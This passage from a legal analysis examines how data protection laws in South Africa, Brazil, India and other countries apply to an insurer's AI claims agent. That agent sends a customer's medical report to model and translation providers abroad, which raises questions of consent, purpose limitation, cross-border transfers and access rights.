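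India's notice requirements are stricter about the data and looser about the recipients. Rule 3, issued by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, requires an itemised description of the personal data and a specific description of the goods, services or uses that the processing enables. The customer must be able to understand the notice without reading anything else, and it must include a link for withdrawing consent. Neither the rule nor section 5 of the Act requires the insurer to list recipients. An Indian notice can therefore be valid even if nobody knows which translator the agent will pick, but it is difficult to itemise data that the agent will infer, such as a probable pre-existing condition.

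Hong Kong's PCPD recommends that organisations mention their use of agents in the statement they give people when collecting data. Hong Kong's rules require that statement to list the classes of people who may receive the data.

### Testing a later use

Once the insurer has the data, section 15 of POPIA allows further processing only if it is compatible with the original purpose, and the controller has to consider five factors to decide whether it is. The table applies them to the translation at hop 3, the translation company's use of the report to train its own product, and the insurer's reuse of a note in agent memory to price next year's policy.

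| Factor in section 15(2) | Translating the report | Training on the report | Pricing next year's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship between the purposes | Very close, since the insurer cannot judge a report it cannot read | None | Same customer and insurer, but a different decision |
| Nature of the information | Health data with a name on it | Health data with a name on it | Health data, some of it inferred |
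| Consequences for the person | A mistranslation could lead to a wrong refusal | A stranger keeps her report and may reproduce parts of it | A higher premium or no cover |
| How the insurer collected it | She uploaded it to get paid | She uploaded it to get paid, and never dealt with the company | She uploaded it to get paid |
| Contractual rights and obligations | The policy requires the insurer to assess the claim | At most the tool's standard terms, which she never saw | Possibly a policy term on claims history |

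Translation passes easily, and arguably isn't further processing at all, because it is part of settling the claim. Training fails on nearly every factor. Pricing might pass, since insurers normally consider past claims, and section 32 lets them use health data to assess risk if the person has not objected. An insurer that wants to use the report for pricing should tell customers when it collects the report, which would make pricing one of the original purposes.

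None of the five factors is about who receives the data. The translation company's identity matters only indirectly, through the consequences for the patient and any contract. So purpose limitation, which people often cite as the rule that agents break, does little about the most troubling feature of hop 3, the unknown recipient. The rules on security and contracts have to address that.

Some later uses are compatible regardless of the factors, including uses the person consents to and uses of information she deliberately made public. The second exception covers an agent's search of a customer's public social media account to check her story, though the insurer still needs a basis under section 11.

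Article 6 of Brazil's LGPD sets three principles with a similar effect. The purpose must be legitimate, specific, explicit and known to the person; the processing must be compatible with that purpose; and the controller may use only the minimum data it needs. The law does not list factors for judging compatibility, so an insurer has to argue it from the context.

India and Hong Kong give controllers less room to argue that consent covers a new purpose. In India, consent covers the specified purpose, and the Act has no test that would let a controller add a compatible one. Hong Kong's third data protection principle requires consent for any "new purpose", which the PCPD explains as any purpose other than the original purpose of collection or one directly related to it. Translation would be directly related to settling a claim, but pricing next year's policy might not be.

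These rules particularly affect insurers. Bar and Bench's *From appetite to austerity*, a commentary on Indian health insurance, observes that the industry depends on assessing probabilities and analysing old data, and that purpose limitation suits neither well. The older Indian rules gave insurers considerable latitude, which the Act's narrower form of consent ends. An agent with a long memory makes it easier to analyse old data, so insurers will be more tempted to do so as the law becomes stricter.

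Article 23 of China's PIPL requires a controller that gives personal data to another controller to tell the person the recipient's name and contact details, the purpose and method of processing, and the types of data. The controller must also obtain the person's separate consent, so a general consent to the whole service is not enough. Article 13 waives consent where another legal basis applies, such as a contract, and lawyers argue that this waiver covers separate consent too. In Brazil, only a controller that relies on consent needs specific consent to share the data with another controller.

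An agent can meet the Chinese rule at hop 4 because the customer knows which hospital treated her. At hop 3, the rule applies only if the translation company becomes a controller, for example by training on the report. In that case, the insurer would have had to tell the customer the name of a company that its agent had found seconds earlier. The agent could stop and ask for her consent, but a person in a hospital bed is likely to agree to almost anything that gets the bill paid.

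### Whether an open-ended task has a purpose

A deployer gives an agent a goal, and the agent sets itself smaller goals along the way. To settle the claim, it might check that the customer was really in Turkey, compare the bill with typical prices, or look through her earlier claims. One argument is that if a purpose is the reason for using data, each of these smaller goals is a purpose that the insurer neither defined beforehand nor explained to the customer, so no open-ended task can satisfy section 13 of POPIA. Article 8 of Brazil's LGPD seems to support this argument because it makes generic consent void. Several of the organisations in Kim's Korean survey were also unsure about purpose.

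The counterargument is that the agent's task is the purpose and its steps are only means. A human claims handler also decides as she goes whether to phone the hospital or look up a price, and an insurer's privacy notice does not list every call. The definitions of controller in South Africa and India treat purpose and means separately, so a new means does not automatically create a new purpose.

I don't think that reply settles every case. A useful test is whether the stated task rules anything out.

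"Settle this claim under this policy" is a specific purpose. It excludes marketing, and it excludes the customer's medical history before the accident unless the policy makes that relevant. Anyone reading the instruction could also tell that the agent has no reason to search her employer's website. "Look after the customer" is not specific, because it excludes almost nothing the agent might do. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* notes that companies tend to define purposes broadly, for example as "improving services". It proposes judging necessity against the task a user has authorised instead, but acknowledges that it is hard to work out which data a request in ordinary language requires.

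Even a well-defined task doesn't cover a step whose results are used after the task ends. While a claim is open, a note that the customer broke a hip helps settle it. If the agent later reads that note to answer a request for a quote, the insurer is using it for a new purpose. Checking whether a claim is honest is part of settling it, but adding the result to a fraud score for future claims is a new purpose. So is a step that benefits someone other than the customer and the insurer, such as the translation company using the data for training.

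The purpose can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. The insurer's agent might ask a second agent to "summarise this patient's medical history" when it needed only the date of the fracture. The second agent receives that instruction but not the claim, so it cannot tell that most of the history is irrelevant. PCPD advises organisations to define the purposes for which an agent will process data and the circumstances in which a person must oversee it. For the insurer, this could mean listing the steps that fall within "settling a claim" and requiring the agent to stop and ask before taking any other.

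### Brazil's order against Meta

ANPD has already acted against a company that gave old data a new purpose. On 2 July 2024, it ordered Meta to stop using personal data to train AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Faces Suspension of AI Data Training in Brazil* reports that Meta had changed its privacy policy to allow training on public data and users' posts on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. The order took effect immediately, with a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) for each day of non-compliance.

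The Brazilian Report (2024) quotes ANPD as saying that people would not necessarily have expected companies to train AI on information they had shared many years earlier, before such systems were in use. ANPD added that Facebook alone had 102 million active users in Brazil. Meta replied that it was disappointed, that AI training was not unique to its services, and that it was more transparent than many competitors.

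The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* describes three rounds in the case: the suspension, a decision to uphold it, and a plan of action from Meta. The disputes included whether Meta could rely on legitimate interests, how easily people could opt out, whether the training involved sensitive data, and how to protect children. According to Digital Policy Alert, ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August 2024 after approving a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify Facebook and Instagram users, describe the training more precisely in its privacy notice, and tell people about their right to object.

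The decisions were preliminary, so they did not settle whether legitimate interests can support AI training, but they do show what remedy ANPD would accept. The translation company at hop 3 could not offer that remedy because, unlike Meta, it has no user account through which to notify the person concerned. It has only a medical report with a name on it and no relationship with the patient. It could not rely on legitimate interests in Brazil anyway, because the report is health data.

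### Withdrawing consent

Withdrawal of consent matters most in India, where more processing depends on consent. Section 11 of South Africa's POPIA lets people withdraw consent at any time, but this does not affect processing on another basis. A customer whose insurer relies on the contract therefore has no consent to withdraw. She can object on reasonable grounds to processing based on legitimate interests, and the insurer must then stop, but she has no such right against processing under the contract. Brazil's LGPD also allows withdrawal at any time, through a free and simple procedure.

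In India, withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it. The customer bears the consequences. For example, her insurer may be unable to pay a claim if it can no longer read her medical report. Once she withdraws, section 6(6) requires the controller to stop processing her data within a reasonable time and to "cause its Data Processors to cease", unless the law requires or authorises the processing without consent. In the Act's illustration, a telecom customer decides to receive bills only in an app, and the company has to make its contractor stop emailing them. The company can do this by sending one message to a contractor it already knows.

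The claims agent presents a harder problem. Suppose the customer withdraws her consent while the agent is on the fourth of seven rounds:

- **The platform** has to halt the running task. If the withdrawal only changes a field in the customer database, the agent will carry on, because it is working from the text it already has. The program would have to check the customer's consent before each call.
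- **The model provider** finishes each call in seconds, so there may be nothing left to stop except the use of stored copies. Google, for instance, keeps prompts and outputs from its Gemini developer service for 55 days to detect violations of its policies, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*.
- **The translation company** counts as a processor in India even without a contract, so the insurer has to make it stop. It may have nothing but a web address in a log and no right to demand anything.
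- **The hospital** is a separate controller, and section 6(6) does not cover it.

The translation company may also have passed the report to its own model provider. That provider is arguably the insurer's processor too, but the insurer cannot send a stop order to a company it doesn't know exists. The Act requires controllers to make their processors stop, with no exception for processors they don't know about. In practice, the insurer could log every recipient at the time of the call and use only tools that accept a cancellation message.

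The insurer must stop its agents from using the report but cannot delete it yet, because the Rules require an Indian controller to keep the data and logs for at least a year. An agent that searches its memory by default could retrieve the report in a later task unless the insurer moves it somewhere the agent cannot reach.

### Preferences that software can read

Agents would pass on a person's withdrawal of consent more reliably if each message between them carried the person's choices in a form that software could act on. The web has tried similar approaches. The Platform for Privacy Preferences let websites describe their practices in machine-readable form, and Do Not Track later let browsers ask sites not to track their users. Both failed because nobody enforced them, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*. A newer signal, Global Privacy Control, has done better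 because Californian law requires businesses to honour it as an opt-out from the sale and sharing of data. California will also require every browser to include it from 2027.

A browser can attach such a signal to everything it sends. An agent pipeline has no single point where this can be done, because each agent makes its own calls and the user often knows only the agent she started. The researchers therefore listed preferences that could pass from agent to agent. These preferences cover whether an agent may be present, what data it may collect, how it may later use that data, whether it may stay after the task ends, and which decisions it may make alone. By default, an agent may use data only for the task the user requested.

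In October 2026 the team compared this list with the documented settings of 30 AI products from 18 companies, including chatbots, agents and platforms for building them. Of 788 settings and actions, 72% matched a category on the list. The controls that bear on secondary use were much less common:

| Control | Products that offer it |
|---|---|
| Opting out of sale or sharing for advertising | 14 of 29 |
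| Opting out of analytics or product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Opting out of review by people | 6 of 30 |

Companies documented the default state of only 40% of the settings. The team, working from the United States, reviewed company documentation but did not test whether the controls worked. Customers in Brazil or India may see different options, and business contracts may include better ones.

The team also built eight prototypes with the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents exchange messages. Neither protocol has a field for privacy preferences, so the prototypes carried them in a general-purpose field for extra information. In one prototype, a patient asks about her blood pressure, and the conversation also goes to an analytics log, a training dataset and an advertising platform unless a privacy preference is set. She receives the same answer either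 way. Another prototype compares each tool with a record of what the user agreed to at sign-up and blocks any new kind of tool until the user approves it. A check like that at hop 3 would have stopped the claims agent before it sent the report.

These results show that the signals can work when every party cooperates, but the researchers controlled the parties in their prototypes. The prototype that queried eight technology publishers was closer to real conditions. Publishers that honoured the preference stopped logging the agent's calls, but the model provider's record barely changed. The researchers also note that users can inspect an agent on their own computer but must trust a company that runs one in the cloud.

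None of the three main laws requires anyone to honour such a signal, but parts of them could give it legal effect. Section 7(a) of the Indian Act stops applying once a person has "indicated" that she does not consent, and the wording does not prevent software from conveying this. Brazil's LGPD accepts an express withdrawal, and a clear signal could count as one. POPIA fits less well because an objection to processing based on legitimate interests must follow a prescribed procedure and give reasonable grounds relating to the person's own situation. A standing signal that is the same for everyone cannot supply those grounds. The signal might work for direct marketing, where section 11 requires no reasons.

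## Sending data to model and tool providers abroad

A legal basis allows the insurer to use the medical report, but not necessarily to send it abroad. South Africa and Brazil require a separate ground for the transfer, and India's government can restrict it. The model provider, the translation company and the hospital are all likely to be outside the customer's country, so most of the travel claim depends on these rules.

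### Where the claim goes

The hosting platform at hop 1 is the easiest to keep within the home country. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now available in the South America (São Paulo)* (2026) that it would host agents in Brazil from May, partly to help customers that must keep data in a particular place.

At hop 2 the destination can change from one call to the next, because cloud companies run the same model in many data centres and send each request wherever there is capacity. In *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), AWS offered to route requests to any of its supported commercial regions so that customers could get more work done at busy times. Microsoft says its "global" deployments send each request to the data centre with the best availability. The claims agent calls its model seven times,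 so data centres in several countries could each receive the medical report.

Microsoft keeps stored data in the geography the customer chose, even when it processes prompts elsewhere, but its geographies are as broad as "Americas" and "Middle East & Africa". On AWS, a setting called an inference profile determines which regions may process a request. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* explains that the list of regions for a global profile can change as the company adds more, while the list for a profile tied to one geography, such as the EU, stays the same. An Indian customer that uses Claude models through worldwide routing can check its logs to see which region handled each request, according to daily.dev's *Access Anthropic Claude models in India on Amazon Bedrock*, but by then the data has already been sent there.

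The three laws define a transfer differently. Section 72 of South Africa's POPIA depends on where the recipient is, while the Indian rule depends on whether the data leaves the country. Brazil's Resolution 19 (ANPD, 2024) covers transmitting data, sharing it, or giving a company abroad access to it. If an American provider runs a model in São Paulo and its engineers in California can open the logs, the insurer has probably made a transfer under Brazilian law even though the files never left Brazil.

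Brazil's transfer rules don't cover the common case in which a person gives data directly to a company abroad, because ANPD treats this as collection. These transfer rules therefore don't apply when a Brazilian types a request into a consumer agent hosted in the United States, although the LGPD may still apply to the supplier. The insurer can't use this exception because its customers give their data to a Brazilian company, which then sends it abroad.

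### South Africa's five grounds

Under section 72, in the Government Gazette text, a controller in South Africa may transfer personal data to a third party in a foreign country only on one of five grounds:

- The recipient is subject to a law, binding corporate rules or a binding agreement that provides adequate protection.
- The person consents to the transfer.
- The transfer is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller.
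- The transfer is necessary for a contract that the controller makes with someone else in the person's interest.
- The transfer benefits the person, it isn't reasonably practicable to get her consent, and she would probably give it.

Section 72 seems to apply to a model provider that only works for the insurer, because its definition of binding corporate rules, a group of companies' internal privacy policies, covers transfers to an operator (a processor) abroad. The provider could still argue that it is not a "third party", since European law does not count processors as third parties.

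Protection is adequate under the first ground if it upholds principles substantially similar to POPIA's own and includes rules substantially similar to section 72 on onward transfers, meaning further transfers by the recipient to someone else abroad. The Act has no list of approved countries, so each controller makes its own assessment. POPIA protects companies' data as well as people's, while European law protects only people's. If an insurer also covers companies, a recipient's European obligations may therefore be adequate for the customer with the broken hip but not for a corporate client.

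None of the other four grounds has a condition about onward transfers. The insurer's contract with the customer is the ground that takes the least paperwork and protects the customer least. If the insurer relies on it, section 72 does not limit where the recipient sends the report next.

Section 57 also requires the controller to get prior authorisation from the Information Regulator before it transfers health data or children's data to a third party in another country "that does not provide an adequate level of protection". It is unclear whether the country or the third party has to provide the protection. If it's the country, nearly every medical report sent to the United States needs authorisation, because the United States has no general federal privacy law. If it's the third party, a binding agreement is enough. The second reading seems better because section 57 refers back to section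 72, under which a binding agreement can provide adequate protection. An insurer that wants to be sure could still apply for authorisation.

The insurer must notify the Regulator and wait. The Regulator has four weeks to decide whether to investigate further, and then up to 13 weeks to investigate. If it misses a deadline, the insurer may assume that the decision is in its favour. One authorisation covers later transfers of the same kind, and organisations in a sector with a code of conduct in force do not need authorisation. Transferring the data without notifying the Regulator is an offence. Section 57 makes no exception for consent, so the insurer needs authorisation even if the customer agrees to the transfer.

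### Brazil's standard clauses and its decision on the EU

Inside Privacy's *Brazil Issues New Regulation on International Data Transfers* sorts the LGPD's mechanisms for transferring data abroad into three groups: an ANPD decision that the destination protects data adequately, a contract or set of group rules that provides guarantees, and a list of specific cases. Those cases include the person's specific consent to the transfer and a contract with that person. The 2024 regulation requires the controller to have both one of these mechanisms and a legal basis for the processing.

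ANPD has made one adequacy decision so far. ANPD (2026) recognised the European Union on 26 January 2026, the same day that the European Commission's *Decisión de Ejecución (UE) 2026/179 de la Comisión* (2026) recognised Brazil. ANPD's decision also covers Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It excludes transfers made only for public safety, defence, state security or criminal investigations, and ANPD must reassess it within four years. A Brazilian insurer can therefore send a claim to a company in Sweden without a transfer contract, but not to one in the United States or Turkey.

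For other countries, companies usually use ANPD's standard contract clauses. The exporter and importer must include the clauses in their contract in full and without changes. Companies that already used other contract clauses for transfers had until 23 August 2025 to switch to ANPD's. The parties describe the data, its purpose, the storage period and the security measures, with additional safeguards for health data. The importer accepts ANPD's supervision, and data subjects can sue either party in Brazil.

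The clauses also require the parties to either rule out onward transfers or describe which ones the importer may make. An importer that uses this permission must have a written contract with the next recipient that includes the same safeguards, and it is responsible for that recipient's violations. In either case, the importer can also make an onward transfer under another mechanism that Brazilian law accepts.

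An American provider may prefer to offer the European standard clauses, which its customers elsewhere already sign. ANPD could recognise foreign clauses as equivalent, but according to its web page *International Data Transfer*, it has not recognised any. It also has not approved any custom clauses or binding corporate rules. For now, the Brazilian insurer needs to attach ANPD's own clauses to its contract with the provider.

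The regulation also affects Brazilian tool providers in foreign pipelines. Article 4 of the LGPD exempts some data that comes from abroad, but ANPD reads the exemption narrowly. It covers data that only passes through Brazil, and it covers data that returns to its country of origin only if an adequacy decision for that country expressly provides for this. The EU decision has no such provision, so a Brazilian company that translates a file for a French insurer has to follow the LGPD.

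### India's power to restrict transfers

India, by contrast, allows transfers by default. Section 16 of the DPDP Act lets the government restrict transfers to countries it names, and stricter rules in other laws continue to apply. Under Rule 15, issued by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, the government can also set requirements for making data available to a foreign state, or to a person or body under its control. The rule is mainly about foreign governments and does not require a contract with an ordinary company.

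Rule 13 places a further restriction on large controllers. The government can, on the recommendation of a committee it sets up, specify personal data that a "significant data fiduciary" must not transfer out of India. The restriction also covers "traffic data pertaining to its flow". In an agent pipeline, that could include the log of tool calls as well as the claim itself, so an insurer under such an order might have to keep both its model and its debugging records in the country.

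These rules start in May 2027. Until then, the 2011 rules on sensitive data apply, and they set stricter conditions than the new ones for sending a medical report abroad. The recipient must ensure the same level of protection as the Indian company, and either the transfer must be necessary for a contract with the person or the person must have consented to it.

Since 2015, India's insurance regulator has required insurers to hold records of policies and claims in data centres in India. Using a model provider abroad that processes a claim and keeps no data may be compatible with that rule, because the insurer's record stays in India. Storing a summary of each claim in an agent's memory abroad is harder to reconcile with it.

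### South Korea and China

Article 28-8 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act bans transfers abroad unless an exception applies. The exceptions include separate consent, certification of the recipient, and a finding by the regulator, PIPC, that the destination's protection is equivalent. Sending data to a model provider would probably fall under the exception for outsourced processing or storage that is necessary for a contract with the data subject. To use this exception, the controller must state in its privacy policy, or tell the person directly, what data it transfers, to which country, when and how, the recipient's name and contact details, the recipient's purpose and retention period, and how to refuse the transfer. The same rules apply when the recipient sends the data on to a third country.

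In 2025, PIPC found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had broken these rules by sending Korean users' data abroad without consent or proper disclosure. The data included users' chatbot prompts, which went to a cloud company in China.

In China, the route depends on how many people's data the controller sends abroad in a calendar year. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, set the current thresholds in March 2024:

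| Data sent abroad since 1 January | Route |
|---|---|
| Non-sensitive data of fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Non-sensitive data of 100,000 to 1 million people | File a standard contract with CAC, or obtain certification |
| Sensitive data of fewer than 10,000 people | File a standard contract with CAC, or obtain certification |
| Non-sensitive data of 1 million people or more, or sensitive data of 10,000 or more | Pass a CAC security assessment |

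Operators of critical infrastructure need the assessment however many people's data they export, and so does anyone exporting "important data", meaning information that could affect national security or the economy. Health data is sensitive, so exporting one medical report can require a filed contract, while exporting 99,000 email addresses requires nothing. Transfers necessary for a contract with the person are exempt, and the rule's examples include cross-border shopping, payments and hotel bookings. An insurance claim involving a foreign hospital resembles these, but sending the report to a company in a third country for translation is less obviously necessary.

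### Hops 2 and 3 under the three main laws

Hop 2 is manageable in all three countries for an insurer that has chosen its model provider in advance. Hop 3, where the agent has just found a translation company, is much harder. The Indian entries in the table describe the law that applies from May 2027.

| | South Africa | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hop 2: ground** | Binding agreement, or the contract with the customer | Standard clauses, or the EU decision if the model runs there | None needed unless the government restricts the transfer |
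| **Hop 2: document** | Agreement with principles like POPIA's and a rule on onward transfers | ANPD's clauses, unaltered | Ordinary processor contract |
| **Hop 3: ground** | Contract with the customer, if the transfer is necessary, or an adequate foreign law | The EU decision if the company is there, otherwise probably none | None needed unless the government restricts the transfer |
| **Hop 3: document** | Probably the Regulator's authorisation, unless the protection is adequate | Standard clauses that nobody has signed | Processor contract that nobody has signed |
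| **What the customer must learn** | That her data goes abroad, and how well the destination protects it | The destination country, purpose, duration and security measures, if the insurer uses the clauses | Nothing about the country |

At hop 2, the South African insurer's best option is the binding agreement. It can combine this with the security contract that POPIA already requires for processors, and on the better reading of section 57 the agreement also makes prior authorisation unnecessary. POPIA prescribes no wording for the agreement, so the European clauses that a provider offers may be sufficient. Relying on the customer's contract is riskier because the insurer has to show that the transfer is necessary to pay her claim, and it would need prior authorisation if the protection abroad is inadequate.

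The Brazilian insurer could also try the contract mechanism, but it has two weaknesses. The LGPD's transfer article refers to the contract basis in Article 7, while health data has its own list of bases in Article 11, so the mechanism may not cover a medical report. Using an American model is also convenient for settling claims but not clearly necessary. Standard clauses avoid both problems. If the hosting platform in Brazil buys the model, the platform and the provider sign a version for two processors, in which the platform names the insurer and declares that it follows the insurer's written instructions.

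The insurer must also publish a page about the transfer in plain Portuguese, and give customers the full clauses within 15 days if they ask. In South Africa, section 18 of POPIA requires the insurer to take reasonable steps to tell the customer about the transfer before she uploads her claim, so the app's notice should mention it. In India, the notice doesn't need to name the destination country.

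At hop 3, the Indian insurer's only problem is the missing contract, not the transfer abroad. Its South African sister company can argue that the claim can't proceed without a translation, but that doesn't make it necessary to use this particular translation company abroad. If the translation company is in a country without adequate protection, the South African insurer would also have had to notify the Regulator weeks before its agent found the company. In Brazil, the transfer is lawful if the agent happens to pick a translator in Lisbon, but it probably has no valid mechanism if the agent picks one in Singapore.

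### Where transfer rules stop fitting

Transfer rules require the controller to know the destination. ANPD's regulation requires the insurer to publish "the country of destination", in the singular. An importer that signs the standard clauses also declares that it knows of no law in the recipient country that would prevent it from complying. A provider that processes requests wherever it has capacity can make that declaration honestly only if it has examined the law of every country where it might process them. The insurer can publish the full list of those countries, but the customer would learn little about where her report went, and the list becomes inaccurate when the provider adds a region.

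A geographic profile solves much of this because its list doesn't change. Article 4 of the Brazilian regulation also helps the insurer by requiring processors to supply the information the controller needs to assess a transfer. A Brazilian customer will therefore find it hard to lawfully use a provider that won't disclose its locations.

The signature requirement is a bigger obstacle for tools that an agent finds by itself. An agent can accept terms electronically, but ANPD's clauses also require a description of the transfer and details of the security measures. Clause 9 may solve this, because it lets another company join an existing set of clauses as exporter or importer by completing and signing a document, if the original parties agree. A registry could use it to bring each translation company into the same agreement before listing it. This would take some organising, and ANPD has not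 said whether the original parties can agree in advance to all future members.

Onward transfer is the least visible part of the chain. Suppose the translation company is in the Netherlands and sends the Turkish text to a model provider in a third country. A Brazilian insurer needs no standard clauses to send the text to the Netherlands, and European law governs the onward transfer, so the patient has some protection throughout. But nobody has to tell the insurer about the onward transfer. If the insurer had used the standard clauses, the published notice would have had to include onward transfers and their recipients. The translation company's country therefore affects what the insurer and its customer are entitled to know.

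If the hosting platform is abroad, the insurer's own agent can make an onward transfer. An agent that runs on a server in Virginia and calls a tool in Singapore sends the report from one foreign country to another. Brazil's standard clauses allow this only if the parties authorised it or another mechanism applies. South African law is less clear. Section 72 applies to a "responsible party in the Republic", and the insurer would probably have to treat the platform's transfer as its own, since the platform acts on its behalf. But the Act addresses transfers between two foreign countries only through the protections that the first recipient must have.

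Australia relies less on documents. Under its Privacy Act, an organisation that discloses personal information to an overseas recipient must take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient follows the Australian privacy principles, and is generally accountable if the recipient doesn't. This rule suits AI agents better, because the organisation remains responsible even for a recipient it never examined. But the organisation decides what steps are reasonable, and the patient learns nothing about the destination until something goes wrong.

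### Keeping the data at home

The insurer could require the model provider to process everything in one country. Microsoft offers this, but the newest models are often missing. Its list from mid-2026 shows which OpenAI models it would run entirely within each country:

| Country | Newest OpenAI language model with in-country processing | Version |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | GPT-4o | May 2024 |
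| Brazil | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 |
| India | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 |

All of these required the customer to reserve capacity in advance, which suits a large insurer better than a small one. At that time, customers in the three countries who deployed GPT-5.5 (from April 2026) in their own country could get it only through worldwide routing. An insurer that insists on local processing may therefore have a less capable agent, which could misread the hospital's report or refuse a valid claim. Other providers have different lists, and Microsoft may have added models since.

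A regional zone is a practical compromise. Microsoft has zones for the United States and the European Union, and the EU zone offered GPT-5.5 on ordinary pay-per-use terms. If a Brazilian insurer uses the EU zone, the EU decision covers the processing without standard clauses, provided that no company outside the area has access to the data. A South African insurer could argue that European law gives its individual customers adequate protection. Neither insurer gains much from the American zone. Both should also check where their accounts store data, since Microsoft treats storage and processing separately.

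Fixing the region for model calls (hop 2) does not control where tool calls send data (hop 3). The agent could keep every model call in Brazil and still send the report to a translator on another continent. To prevent that, the platform would have to block calls to tools outside approved countries, using the provider's registered address and its actual hosting locations, but a registry entry might not include either.

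Running a model locally avoids the question of sending data abroad for the step that model performs. The insurer can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and run it on the insurer's own servers. Such a model can also translate the report, which would eliminate hop 3. It doesn't matter which country the model was trained in, because the data stays with the insurer. The insurer has to pay for the hardware, maintain the system, and check the quality of the medical Turkish, which it might otherwise have left to a specialist. For a company that handles only a few foreign claims a month, a contract with one translation company would probably be cheaper.

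The insurer can also replace the patient's identifiers with codes before the call and restore them when the translation returns. POPIA does not apply to de-identified data, but it is unclear whose ability to identify the patient matters. If the insurer's ability matters, the coded data is still personal because the insurer holds the key, and section 72 still applies. If only the recipient's matters, the Act may not cover the transfer.

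The European Union's Court of Justice considered a similar question in September 2025, in a dispute about coded comments that an EU banking authority had shared with the consultancy Deloitte. It held that coded data is not necessarily personal for a recipient that can't reasonably identify the people. The sender still had to tell those people about the recipient when it collected the data, because the sender could identify them. A South African or Brazilian court might find the ruling persuasive but does not have to follow it.

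India's Rule 6 treats such codes as a security measure, like masking, and does not exempt coded data from the Act. A cautious insurer in any of the three countries would therefore code the data to limit harm and still find a legal ground for the transfer.

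## Access, correction and deletion across several parties

After the insurer shares the medical report, the customer may want to know where it went. Suppose the insurer pays only half her claim because its agent noted a "probable pre-existing bone disease", which she does not have. The translation company had mistaken a Turkish phrase about a bruised bone for one about a brittle bone, and the model drew its conclusion from the translation. She asks the insurer what it holds about her and who has received it, then asks it to correct the mistake and delete her file. Whether she can also contest the decision is a separate question.

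### What she can ask the insurer

Section 23 of POPIA (Government Gazette text) lets anyone with adequate proof of identity ask a controller, free of charge, whether it holds information about them. They can also ask for the record or a description of it, including "the identity of all third parties, or categories of third parties" that have or have had access. The controller may charge a prescribed fee for this second request, but must give a written estimate first.

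The Act doesn't specify who chooses between names and categories of recipients. An insurer would probably assume that it can choose, and reply only "translation services". In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the European Union's Court of Justice considered similar wording and held that the person is entitled to the names unless the controller cannot identify the recipients or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. A South African court doesn't have to agree, but it would have a practical reason to, because a person needs to know who received a report to ask them to delete it.

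Article 18 of Brazil's LGPD gives her the right to access her data, to have anything incomplete, inaccurate or out of date corrected, and to learn which public and private bodies the controller has shared it with. It is unclear whether a company that only works for the insurer counts as one of those bodies. The law's definition of shared use includes international transfers, so the insurer probably has to name the American model provider even if it does not have to name a hosting platform in São Paulo.

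India requires the most precise answer. Section 11 of the DPDP Act (Ministry of Law and Justice text) lets her obtain a summary of her data and of what the insurer does with it, the identity of every controller and processor that received it, and a description of what was shared. The Act doesn't let the insurer name only categories of recipients instead. An insurer whose agent picked a translator from a registry must therefore be able to name that translator.

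However, she can use the Indian right only against a controller to which she gave consent or volunteered her data. If the translation company trains a product on the report, it becomes a controller, but she never gave it anything, so section 11 does not entitle her to an answer from it. Her daughter, whose name was on the hospital's invoice, has no such right against the insurer either. Both can still raise a grievance about a breach of the Act and then complain to the Data Protection Board. The government can also exempt classes of controllers, including Indian startups, from section 11. These provisions take effect in May 2027. Until then, the 2011 rules let people review and correct the information they provided.

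Hong Kong's sixth data protection principle covers access and correction but doesn't entitle her to a list of recipients.

| Law | Deadline for access | Deadline for correction or deletion | Telling recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPIA | "Reasonable time" | Written notice of the outcome within 30 days | Required if the change affects a decision and telling them is reasonably practicable |
| LGPD | Short answer at once, full statement within 15 days | At once, or an explanation of the delay | Required at once, unless impossible or disproportionate |
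| DPDP Act | None, but a grievance must get a reply within 90 days | None | Processors must erase; no rule on passing on corrections |
| PDPO (Hong Kong) | 40 days | 40 days for correction; no individual right to deletion | Corrected copy to those who received the data in the past 12 months |

In South Africa, Regulation 3 of the Information Regulator's *Regulations relating to the Protection of Personal Information* (2018), as amended in April 2025, counts the 30-day deadline from "receipt of the outcome of the request". The insurer produces that outcome, so on a literal reading the 30 days start only when the insurer decides. Novation Consulting's *Understanding the Amended POPIA Regulations* (2025) counts from the day the request arrives, which is the safer reading for an insurer. The person making the request can do so by WhatsApp or telephone, and the insurer must record the call.

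ANPD has drafted a regulation that would fill in Brazil's missing deadlines. The Attorney-General's Office (Advocacia-Geral da União) reviewed the draft in *Parecer nº 00056/2025/GAB/PFE/ANPD/PGF/AGU* (2025). Controllers would have 30 days to correct data. If a person withdraws consent, controllers would have 30 days to make sure that every copy is deleted, including those held by companies with which they shared the data. They could not refuse a request by invoking trade secrets in general terms.

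The draft is not in force. At the end of June 2026, the board had still not decided whether to open a public consultation, according to Machado and Vieira (2026) in *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026*, an ANPD progress report. ANPD could act on complaints sooner, because it chose data subjects' rights as one of four priority areas for 2026–27 (MLex, *ANPD approves Priority Topics Map for 2026–27*).

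### Whether a processor owes her an answer

If the insurer's reply names the hosting platform, the customer may write to the platform directly. In South Africa, the platform has no duty to act on her request, because sections 23 and 24 of POPIA bind only the controller, and section 20 requires the platform to keep the data confidential. Platforms in India and Hong Kong are in the same position.

Brazil's data protection law is ambiguous about a processor's role in these requests. Article 18 lets a person obtain access, correction and deletion "from the controller", but its third paragraph lets them address the request to an "agente de tratamento", a term that also covers processors. The next paragraph, on how to reply, mentions only the controller. Under either reading, it would be sensible for a processor to forward the request and tell the person it has done so.

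The insurer therefore has to reach the copies on her behalf. POPIA's correction right covers information in the insurer's "possession or under its control", which includes the platform's copy because the contract gives the insurer control over it. The insurer has no contract with the translation company, so it is harder to say that the insurer controls that company's copy. India's law avoids this question because section 8(7) requires the controller to make its processors erase the data it gave them, with or without a contract.

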